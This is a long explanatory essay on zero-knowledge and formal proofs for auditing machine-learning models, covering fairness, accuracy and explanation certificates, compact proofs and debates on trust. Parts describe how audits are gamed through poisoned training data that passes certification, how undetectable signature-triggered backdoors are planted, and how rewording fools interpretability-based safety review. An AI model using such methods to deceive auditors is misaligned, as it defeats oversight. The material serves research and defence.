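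Software can have errors even when its design is correct. Anthropic used its model Claude to help build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs) and that the team does not promise that they match.

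The released software includes two programs for checking proofs. The fast one is written in C++, and the team has only tested it. The slow one is written in Lean, and the team has proved that it accepts only statements the security theorem covers. The two agreed on every proof the team tried. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. If the checking program is sound, errors in the proof-producing program cannot get a false claim accepted, but they could reveal something about the model's weights.

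A court would have fewer decisions to prove than a chatbot company, so it could use the slow program. Somebody would still have to read the Lean theorem to make sure it means what the court thinks it means, because Lean checks only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Rahul Dalal, who worked on FlashProve, ran into the same limit on another project, which relied on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how he had Claude translate the main theorems into Lean. He considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for thorough review by other cryptographers.

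## Can a proof certify that a model is fair or accurate?

A proof of inference can be valid even if the model is bad. A property certificate is meant to address this by proving that a committed model passes a stated test.

### One model for the auditor, another for the public

Anchuri and colleagues describe a fraud called fairwashing, in which a company uses a biased model for its customers but switches to an unbiased one during an audit.

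A commitment prevents the swap if the county uses the same one throughout. The county first proves that the committed network passes the test, then attaches a proof to every label that the same network produced it. Without these later proofs, the certificate might describe a network that the county never uses.

Proving every decision takes a lot of computation for a company that makes millions of them. In *OATH*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) propose proving only a random sample. The customer signs the application, the company signs the answer, and the customer sends the auditor a hash of both. Later the auditor picks the sample, and the company has to prove that its certified model gave those answers. The company cannot alter the records, because they would no longer match the hashes. As with other sampling methods, it could still use another model for a handful of customers with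 little risk of being caught.

### Accuracy on past cases

Let h be the hidden model and S a list of n past cases with known outcomes. An accuracy certificate proves that the committed model satisfies

(number of cases in S that h gets wrong) / n ≤ t,

where t is the highest error rate allowed. The auditor knows the cases and the limit but never sees the model. *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020) introduced a way to prove such statements for decision trees.

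The direct method is to prove the model's output for every case and then count the errors. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) needed less than two seconds on a laptop to prove a small network's outputs for 5,278 people in a version of the COMPAS data. But the time needed grows with the number of cases and the size of the model. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, they cite an estimate of 6,227 days.

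Faster proof systems have since made proofs about much larger models feasible. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word or how much its results differ between two sets of texts. The owner commits to the model, the auditor then picks the texts, and the owner proves the result. The reported timings cover only the main operations inside the model, so a complete proof would take longer.

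### Equal treatment of groups

The county might also want to limit the difference in false alarm rates, which was at the centre of ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS. Among the people in S who did not reoffend, let N_A and N_B be the numbers in groups A and B, and let F_A and F_B be the numbers whom the model flagged anyway. The certificate proves that

|F_A/N_A − F_B/N_B| ≤ t.

OATH covers this measure and three others. The simplest is demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that gets a favourable result. A lender can check it without waiting to see who repays.

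FairZK avoids testing the model on individual people. It calculates an upper limit on the difference between two groups from the model's weights and some general statistics about the groups, such as a census might provide. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, has the simplest formula. For each input, let w be its weight, d the difference between the two groups' averages, and r the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average. The upper limit is

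0.25 × |sum of w × d| + 0.5 × (sum of |w| × r).

Suppose the number of arrests is the model's only input and has a weight of 0.5. One group averages two arrests, the other averages one, and one person has ten more arrests than their group's average. The formula then gives a limit of 0.125 + 2.5 = 2.625. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a proof that the county's model stays within this limit would show nothing about fairness.

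Every limit in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was above 1, the largest difference possible. For one network trained on the COMPAS data, the limit was 172.99, while the real difference between the groups was 0.249. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest using the limit as a score to compare models of the same design. Among such models, lower scores did go with smaller differences, but not in proportion. Between two networks trained on income data, the real difference fell from 9.5 percentage points to 0.7, while the score only fell from 57.0 to 54.8. The score is even less reliable for comparing different designs. The fairest network for German credit data had a real difference of 1.4 points and a score of 301, while the COMPAS network had a difference of 24.9 points and a score of about 173, so a regulator could not set one maximum score for everybody.

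The fairest COMPAS network had no measurable difference between groups, but it was right only 52% of the time. A model that gives everyone the same label also shows no difference between groups by this measure, so a fairness certificate is of little use without an accuracy certificate.

### Similar treatment of similar people

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each customer a certificate about their own case. If f is the model and x* is the customer's record, the certificate states a distance ε and proves that

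f(x) = f(x*) for every record x whose non-sensitive facts are within ε of those in x*.

The sensitive facts in x, such as sex, can take any value. If a woman's certificate has an ε of 0.3, the bank would have made the same decision about a man whose finances differed from hers by at most 0.3 standard deviations in total.

FairProof works for networks whose units turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible customers into regions with flat walls, and within each region it only calculates weighted sums. The program starts in the customer's region and keeps crossing the nearest wall until it reaches one where the decision changes. It repeats this for every combination of sensitive facts and reports the shortest distance. To reduce the computation the proof needs, it measures the distance to the infinite flat surface containing the wall instead of to the wall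 itself. The reported distance may be too short, but never too long.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, and the tests used networks with only two to eight units per layer. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents a successor, PANDA, which aims to give similar guarantees for larger networks.

Such a certificate would not reveal the problem that Gijs van Dijck saw in OxRec's neighbourhood score. Suppose a bank's model penalises a district where most residents belong to one ethnic group. Changing a customer's recorded ethnicity but not their address does not affect the decision, so the bank can prove that it treats similar people alike, as could a bank that refused everybody.

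### Honest training

Some tests examine a model's training data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system for running such tests. The model's owner commits to the training data and the weights, then proves that a standard training method produced those weights from exactly that data. Anyone can then propose a function F, and the owner proves the value of F(data, weights). F might count the training images that show people from each demographic group, or search for images that resemble a particular photographer's work.

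Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and a small film-recommendation model. Training in whole-number arithmetic reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, measured how changes to the inputs or training settings would affect the recommendations, and required proving the training twice. ZkAudit keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's design. It also does not protect against manipulated ("poisoned") training data.

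*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) found that researchers had worked mostly on proving inference and much less on proving training. One likely reason is the amount of computation that proving training requires. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) reports an overhead of about 4,000 times for logistic regression, one of the simplest methods. Liang and colleagues test the finished language model because proving its whole training would take far too much computation.

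| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, 2024 | similar treatment of people like one customer | about 130 parameters | about 1 to 4 minutes per customer |
| OATH, 2024 | equal treatment of groups among real customers | 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per decision, averaged over all decisions |
| ZkAudit, 2024 | honest training, then any agreed function | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | $108 for a demographic audit of about 1,000 images |
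| FairZK, 2025 | an upper limit on the difference between groups | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | a result on texts that the auditor picks | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

### Who picks the test cases?

A valid certificate can still mislead if somebody has manipulated the data. Suppose the county tests its score on 1,000 people who did not reoffend, 500 in each of two groups. The score flagged 100 people in group A, or 20%, and 150 in group B, or 30%. The difference of 10 percentage points exceeds the limit of 5. Before the county commits to the data, an official deletes 50 of the flagged people in group B. The score now flags 100 of the remaining 450, or 22.2%, so the county can produce a valid proof that it meets the limit. The commitment does not prevent this because it only protects the data from later changes.

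A company can also cheat when the auditor supplies honest data, if it sees the data before training its model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy test. The insurer adds each test case to its training data with the correct answer and surrounds it with almost identical made-up cases labelled "deny". A decision tree trained on this data gets every test case right and denies nearly everyone else.

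*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) warns that machine-learning systems could repeat the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars behaved differently during official tests. The insurer's tree does much the same. A commitment to the model does not prevent this, because the insurer needs only one model to do it. A proof of honest training does not prevent it either, because the insurer did train the tree in the standard way and the dishonesty is in the training data.

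Luck and colleagues tried such attacks on six standard datasets, including the COMPAS data. One model was over 99% accurate in the audit and less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same source. In attacks on fairness tests, the difference between men and women was close to zero in the audit and close to 100 percentage points afterwards. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data usually did not detect the fraud, because the attacker can add copies of the test cases until the two sets look alike. The main experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in those schemes works, but it guarantees the result only for one particular list of cases.

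The main defence is to change the order of events, as Liang and colleagues do. The owner commits to the model first, and only then does the auditor draw the test cases at random. Luck and colleagues prove how much protection this gives in an accuracy test. Suppose the auditor draws n cases and accepts an error rate of up to t + δ on them, where δ is a margin for chance. A model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ then passes with a probability of at most

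2 × e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this probability is less than one in a thousand. A model that passes with 12% errors in the sample therefore almost certainly has an actual error rate of no more than 14%. Smaller samples are less reliable. In the county's example, with 500 people in each group, a score with actual false alarm rates of 20% and 30% would still meet the 5-point limit about 3% of the time.

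The test cases must also be new to the owner, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them. New cases are hard to find for scores that predict whether somebody will reoffend within two years, because court records are often public. An auditor who wants cases that no developer could have seen may have to wait two years after the county commits to its score to learn the outcomes.

OATH solves part of the problem by testing the model on the applications that customers send, which the company cannot choose. It relies on customers telling the truth and not colluding with the company, and on somebody checking that they are real people.

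Luck and colleagues also suggest that the people in a dataset could each sign their own record. This would stop a company from secretly duplicating records, which can undermine certain privacy guarantees, but nobody has yet worked out an efficient version. For the county's data, a court clerk could sign the records. The official could not then invent people, but could still delete 50 records, because the signatures on the rest would remain valid. To prevent deletions, the clerk would have to sign the complete list, or at least the number of people in each group.

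### Who picks the test?

Somebody also has to choose the measure, and this choice can decide the result. By ProPublica's figures, COMPAS would have met a 5-point limit on the difference in predictive value but exceeded the same limit on the difference in false alarm rates by 17 points. A company that is free to choose the measure can certify its model on one that the model passes.

OATH makes a model fairer by giving each group its own threshold. If the county did this, it might flag people in group A at 10 points or more and people in group B at 11 or more. The groups' false alarm rates could become more equal, but two people with identical records could get different labels because of their group. Such a score could pass OATH's test but fail FairProof's. An American lender that set separate thresholds by race would probably break the law against credit discrimination, even with a valid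 certificate of equal treatment.

Sometimes a statute supplies the specification. Policharla gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, which lets American health insurers base premiums only on location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependents. An insurer could prove that its hidden model uses no other inputs. But researchers have shown that facts such as location, age and number of dependents often reveal a person's race or sex, so the model could still discriminate.

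A certificate covers only the people in its data or, if they were sampled at random, the population they came from. OxRec's developers could have proved that their formula was accurate for Swedish prisoners, but this would have been weak evidence of its accuracy for Dutch offenders. Certificates can also go out of date. If the police start to patrol one district more heavily, last year's test will no longer show how the score treats its residents. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues therefore treat proofs as evidence and leave auditors to decide whether a model meets the legal requirements.

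### Behaviour that no test will find

Even a test with fresh data and a well-chosen measure can miss the backdoors that Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir constructed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their theorem for auditors who can only query a model is roughly as follows. Take any classifier h, and assume that secure digital signatures exist. A developer can then build another classifier h′, together with a secret key, such that:

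- anyone with the key can take any input and change it slightly so that h′ changes its answer;
- nobody without the key can find an input on which h and h′ differ, except with negligible probability, in any feasible amount of time.

The developer builds h′ by adding to h a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. If h′ finds one, it reverses h's answer. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as h. In a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, the developer could hide a signature in about 500 pixels by changing the brightness of each by at most one step out of 256, which nobody would see. An auditor will not find a valid signature by chance, because that would amount to forging one.

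The assumption is mild, since much of online security already depends on digital signatures. The input must also be large enough to hold a signature. Photographs and long case files are large enough, but the county's score and OxRec have so few possible inputs that an auditor can try them all.

An auditor who has the weights might notice the signature check, but would not notice the stronger kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built for some simple networks. In these networks, the first layer's weights stay random and training changes only the last layer. The developer runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. This result depends on the more specialised assumption that finding a certain kind of hidden pattern in noisy data is too hard for any computer.

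The developer can therefore get an accuracy or fairness certificate for h′ whenever one is available for h, because the two models agree on every test case that an auditor could realistically find. The certificate would be true, since h′ is as accurate as h on ordinary cases, but it would not cover doctored inputs, such as a photograph that a customer pays the developer to alter.

Explanation methods that rely on queries, such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, do not reveal the backdoor either. If one of them gave noticeably different results for h and h′, an auditor could use it to detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. For the simple networks with the stronger backdoor, the same argument applies to any feasible analysis of the weights.

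The stronger result also limits certificates like FairProof's. In a network with such a backdoor, every input has a close neighbour that gets a different answer, so any valid certificate must state a very short distance. If a fast program could prove longer distances for networks of the same type without a backdoor, it could be used to detect the backdoor, which the result rules out. FairProof's search can succeed because its networks are small enough to examine region by region.

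A proof of how the developer trained the model could help where testing fails. ZkAudit already takes the order of the training cases from a public source of random numbers. If the starting weights also came from such a source, and a proof showed that training used them, the developer could no longer plant a backdoor by choosing the random numbers. The training data would have to come from someone else, because otherwise the developer could manipulate the data instead.

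*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, describes how a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being found. The county's points can illustrate the basic idea. Suppose a hidden model is meant to calculate the points but may contain a backdoor. The defendant's two arrests, age and missed date make the record (2, 1, 1). The court picks random numbers, say (5, 3, 8), and adds them to the record to get (7, 4, 9). The model then scores both of these made-up records. The correct totals are 53 and 65, and the difference is the defendant's 12 points. The model never receives the real record, so a trigger hidden there has no effect. Repeating this with new random numbers guards against occasional wrong answers.

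This works only if the true rule is close to a suitable mathematical form, such as a weighted sum or a polynomial, and the model is right about most of the made-up records. Nobody knows of such a form for recognising faces. If a weighted sum describes the truth well, a court can use an interpretable points formula, in which a developer cannot hide a backdoor.

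## Can an explanation itself be proved?

A property certificate covers how a model treats many people, but someone refused a loan usually wants to know what counted in their own case. Bordt and colleagues showed that the bank can often choose among several explanations and give the one that suits it. A cryptographic proof can limit that choice by showing that the bank ran an agreed explanation method on the same model that made the decision. Other researchers have found that proof can also depend on explanation, because they had to understand a model before they could prove how it behaves in general.

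### An honest run of LIME

In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built such a system for LIME, the method that fits a simple formula to a model's outputs on altered copies of one record. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a secret random number. It either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them too.

LIME's result depends on which altered copies it draws, so a bank that drew them alone could rerun the method until it ranked a harmless fact as most important. To prevent this, the bank fixes a random number and the applicant then sends another. The bank adds the two numbers and puts the sum through a hash function, and the outputs determine how to alter each copy. The bank cannot control the draw, because it cannot change its number after seeing the applicant's.

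The bank then runs the model on the copies (300 in most of the experiments) and proves that the model produced each output. Standard LIME weights the copies with an exponential function, which is awkward to express in whole-number arithmetic, so ExpProof takes the function's values from a lookup table.

The last step is to fit the formula. Proving every step of the search for the best fit would be slow, so ExpProof proves only that the result is close to the best possible. Suppose there is one fact and one copy, and the fact raises the model's score by 3. LIME looks for the weight w that minimises

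½(w − 3)² + |w|,

where |w| is a penalty that keeps explanations short. The best choice is w = 2, which gives a total of 2.5. To prove this, the bank picks any number v from −1 to 1. A standard theorem guarantees that no w can bring the total below −½v² − 3v, and for v = −1 this floor is 2.5. A slightly rounded answer, w = 1.98, gives 2.5002, which is close enough to pass. If the bank wanted to hide the fact and reported w = 0, the total would be 4.5, at least 2 above any floor it could prove.

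LIME reveals little about a decision that is not close. If a defendant had 30 points under the county's rule, every slightly altered copy would also be high risk, and no fact would seem to matter. Yadav and colleagues therefore also built BorderLIME, which moves away from the record in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed.

The tests of both methods used three public datasets, one about income and two about credit, with 14 to 23 facts per person. The models were neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and random forests, each combining the votes of five or six decision trees.

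| Method and model | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, network | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| LIME, forest | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| BorderLIME, network | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| BorderLIME, forest | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

These times are for a version of LIME that gives all copies equal weight, which reduces the computation needed for the proof. To see whether this made the explanations worse, the researchers drew 1,000 points near each applicant and counted how often the simple formula and the model gave the same decision. They found no clear difference between the versions of LIME. BorderLIME did as well as LIME and sometimes better. Using 5,000 copies instead of 300 also helped, but the proof then has to cover an output for each extra copy.

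That would matter a lot for a large model, because even at FlashProve's top speed, proving a language model's outputs on 300 full-length requests would take about 45 minutes on one GPU.

### What an honest run leaves open

ExpProof would have helped CK, the customer whose credit company explained a different calculation from the one used to refuse her. The proof ties the decision and the explanation to the same committed model, so the company could not have explained a different one, by accident or on purpose.

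But the applicant learns only that the bank ran LIME honestly, not that LIME captured the model's reasons. Slack and colleagues designed classifiers that hide their use of race or sex. If the bank used one, it would run LIME exactly as agreed and get a valid proof, even though the explanation named a harmless factor. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company can train a model to produce innocuous explanations. They suggest adding a proof of training, but that would not catch manipulated training data.

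The bank can also still choose LIME's settings, such as how far the copies may differ from the real record. Having to choose them once for everybody instead of case by case is a real improvement, but it would be better if a regulator set them. The applicant also can't learn from the proof how well the simple formula fits. The specification could include this, but the bank would then have to prove the model's output on many more points.

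A faithful explanation can also reveal what the bank wanted to hide. For example, a faithful LIME explanation of the county's point total would come close to revealing the three point values.

### SHAP values and counterfactuals

No published system appears to prove the SHAP values of a decision. The nearest work concerns the Shapley value, the formula from game theory on which SHAP is based. *ZK-Value* (2026) and *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) use zero-knowledge proofs to show how much each piece of training data is worth, so that buyers can pay for it fairly. A general-purpose proof system that *ZK-Value* tested for comparison could not finish a single proof on its smallest dataset. Exact SHAP values for an arbitrary model would also take a lot of computation. With 20 facts, there are about a million combinations of revealed and hidden facts,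 and each requires running the model on the whole baseline group.

Counterfactuals look more promising. If a bank tells an applicant that a slightly higher income would have been enough, it can prove this with one more proof of inference, on the changed record. It is much harder to prove that no smaller change would have worked, which is the guarantee Günther and colleagues found necessary. FairProof comes close for very small networks, because its certificate states a distance within which the decision stays the same. If the certificate gave a distance of 0.3 and the bank proved that its model accepts a record 0.35 away, the applicant would know that the smallest sufficient change is between 0.3 and 0.35. Nobody seems to have combined the two proofs this way.

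*Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI* (Berning, Dunning and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding counterfactuals in data held by several organisations without any of them seeing the others' records. The method does not aim to prove to the affected person that the counterfactual is right.

### Proving that an explanation fits the model

Another group of researchers addresses the question that ExpProof leaves open. They use neural-network verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's outputs across a whole range of inputs. A verifier can compare a network with a simpler stand-in everywhere in that range, while LIME compares them only at the points it samples. The verifier needs the network's weights, so it is a tool for the model's owner or for an auditor with full access.

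In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply this to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe produce a given behaviour. They feed the same image to the full network and to the circuit, with everything outside the circuit frozen, and the verifier proves that the two outputs differ by at most a stated amount for every image in the range. Circuits found by ordinary sampling methods stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

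Explanations of language models often rely on a replacement network, which imitates part of the model but has features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that these labels are fragile. In one example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activated features labeled as being about pathogens, but after a minor rewording it activated features labeled as being about workplace culture. A safety reviewer who relied on the labels would have blocked the original sentence and allowed the reworded version.

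Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the replacement can differ from the original when someone rewords the input. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the difference was larger in later layers. Special training reduced the proven limit by about 90% in one layer, yet only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive rewording. Some of this instability came from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when the researchers swapped one word for a synonym. Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model at once.

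*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves similar statements about attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word counts when a language model processes the next one.

### When a proof needs an explanation

The county's points formula shows how understanding can shorten a proof. To prove that an extra arrest never lowers a defendant's score, someone who knows the formula only has to notice that 3 is positive, while someone who can only run the program has to try every possible record.

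*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each had learned to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers found that the networks do this by giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copying whatever gets the most attention into the answer.

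They then proved lower limits on each network's accuracy. Such a proof has two parts: a theorem that a certain program never overstates any network's accuracy, and a complete record of running that program on this network. The second part is by far the longer, so the number of arithmetic steps is a good measure of the proof's length. These are the averages for three kinds of proof:

| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Numbers left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
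|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's overall structure | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The third column shows how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the proof's assumptions about the network's structure.

The second proof saves so much work because attention produces a weighted average. For the list 7, 12, 40, 31, the simpler lists keep 40 as the largest number and 31 as the last, and use only one other number from the list. If the network is right about all of these, it must also be right about the original list. The program therefore never has to try lists of four different numbers. It somewhat underestimates the network's accuracy because it counts a list as wrong whenever the network gets one of the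 simpler lists wrong, even if the network gets the list itself right.

The shortest proofs go further and replace the network's attention with the simple pattern the researchers had found, in which larger numbers get more attention. The real network deviates slightly from this pattern, and the proof has to cover the case where the deviations do as much harm as possible. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points and five unexplained parts of a network can each shift the lead by up to 3 points. In practice the shifts would mostly cancel out, but the proof has to allow for a loss of 15 points, so it cannot guarantee the answer. With cruder handling of one minor part of the network, the guaranteed accuracy fell to nearly zero.

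Two other results support the link with understanding. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that followed the simple pattern more closely. The researchers also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying and had to do the multiplication there in full, apparently because they did not fully understand how the network copies numbers.

### Do compact proofs scale?

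Later work has extended the method to harder tasks, but not to large models. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two ways of rearranging five objects. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues used a fuller explanation to produce a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

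The checking program must give a valid guarantee whatever explanation it receives, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but never make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. It explains a layer that earlier researchers had checked only by running it on every input. Each unit in the layer acts like a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. It is easy to put an upper limit on the error in such an approximation, so Yip and colleagues could prove something useful about the layer without trying every input.

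In all these studies, people had to write a new proof for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a computer could instead build the proof from a crosscoder, a tool that learns readable features across many layers at once. This gave meaningful guarantees for single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model. The team does not yet consider the method practical for large models.

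### One output or every input

FlashProve can prove the outputs of a model with 400 billion parameters, while compact proofs are still difficult for a model less than a ten-thousandth of that size. To prove a single output, a computer only has to show that it did each step of the arithmetic correctly, and nobody needs to know what the arithmetic means. A guarantee for every input also covers inputs that nobody will ever run, so proving it requires some reason to expect good results on them. Some evidence suggests that this reason must come from human understanding, but that evidence is limited to toy networks, and verifiers can sometimes find a reason mechanically for small networks or narrow ranges of inputs.

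Cryptography could make the longest of Gross and colleagues' proofs quick to check, but somebody would still have to run the network on all 16.8 million lists to produce it.

If there are few possible inputs, though, a computer can simply try them all. Suppose the county's deep network takes the number of arrests, up to 50, and two yes-or-no facts. That makes only 204 possible records. The county could prove that an extra arrest never lowers the score in any of them, even if nobody knew how the network worked. (It could also publish the 204 results as a table, which would be easier to read than the network.)

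Photographs and long case files vary too much for every possible input to be checked. Testing a random sample also requires no understanding of the model, but neither it nor a compact proof that falls short of 100% can rule out rare failures. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists uncovered, and a backdoor might need only one of them.

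## Is justified confidence enough without understanding?

With a proof system like FlashProve, a court could be almost certain that a network had labelled a defendant high risk, although nobody could say why. Anyone who wants proofs to replace explanations altogether has to show that this kind of confidence is enough. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. People want explanations only for the ends they serve, such as catching mistakes or preventing discrimination.
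2. For each of these ends, somebody can write down a property that a computer can check.
3. A proof establishes such a property more reliably than an explanation does.

If all of this is true, proofs can replace explanations. Several philosophers have argued that a system can deserve trust because it is reliable, even if nobody understands it, but cryptography adds less to their case than one might expect.

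### Trust without insight

Doctors often rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible when operating on breast cancer because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, carefully testing a diagnostic system's accuracy matters more than being able to explain the system. Maya Krishnan has argued more generally that interpretability is a means to other ends, which people can often reach without it.

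Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also think that black boxes in medicine are less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars believe. Their view rests on computational reliabilism, which *Grounds for trust* (2019) adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of justified belief. The central claim is short:

if a person's belief in p results from a reliable process m, then that belief is justified.

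Someone who works out that 2 + 2 = 4 is justified in believing it because arithmetic, done normally, gives right answers. *Grounds for trust* applies the same reasoning to computer simulations that give trustworthy results most of the time. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the idea to machine learning. On this account, evidence that people specified, coded, used and maintained the algorithm reliably justifies an output, and nobody has to trace how the model reached it.

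A proof of inference doesn't show that the network is reliable. A network that misdiagnoses 40% of patients can provide a valid proof for every diagnosis, just as one that misdiagnoses 1% can. A reliabilist needs to know the error rates, which a property certificate can supply if an auditor draws the test cases properly. Together, the certificate and the proof give the patient a respectable reason to believe the diagnosis.

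Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, that whether anyone may act on justified confidence is a separate question. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that one of the most common criticisms they received was that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

The medical example also has special features. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, names three: researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to get better. A defendant facing detention before trial has none of these assurances. No court would run a randomised trial of detention, nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, and the defendant and the prosecution want different outcomes.

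The case against explanations has critics even within medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against the charge that a preference for it is a "lethal prejudice" that reduces accuracy. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and software more accurate together. If so, a hospital that drops explanations to gain accuracy could become less accurate instead. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

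### Do machines face a double standard?

People often explain their own decisions badly, and many of their explanations are rationalisations. John Zerilli and colleagues therefore asked in 2019 whether critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. If nobody knows why a judge refused bail, it seems unfair to demand a better explanation of a neural network's decision.

Lazar replies that institutions ask officials which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave and whether they treated similar cases alike, but do not ask them to introspect. A judge can answer all four questions, and Lazar thinks the people who run an algorithm could too.

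An equal standard may also be stricter than it sounds. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI system should be able to explain itself wherever the law would require a person to. Otherwise, officials could avoid giving reasons by delegating decisions to a machine. American judges must explain a criminal sentence, but juries need not explain a verdict, partly because having to do so might expose jurors to public pressure to make popular but legally wrong decisions. Computers are not subject to that pressure, so the jury's exemption should not extend to them.

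### Is an explanation only a means?

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) opens with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He cannot defend himself, and he could not have followed the rules because he never knew them. Vredenburgh says K. lacks "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. People need this wherever an institution they cannot avoid has power over important parts of their lives.

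Vredenburgh agrees that explanations serve an end, but the end is action by the affected person, and good evidence may not be enough for that person to act. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, although he was qualified for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the test might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants with the same information but no lawyer in the family would have done so. A proof that the employer's committed model had given "red" would have confirmed what Behm already knew, but he still would not have known why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

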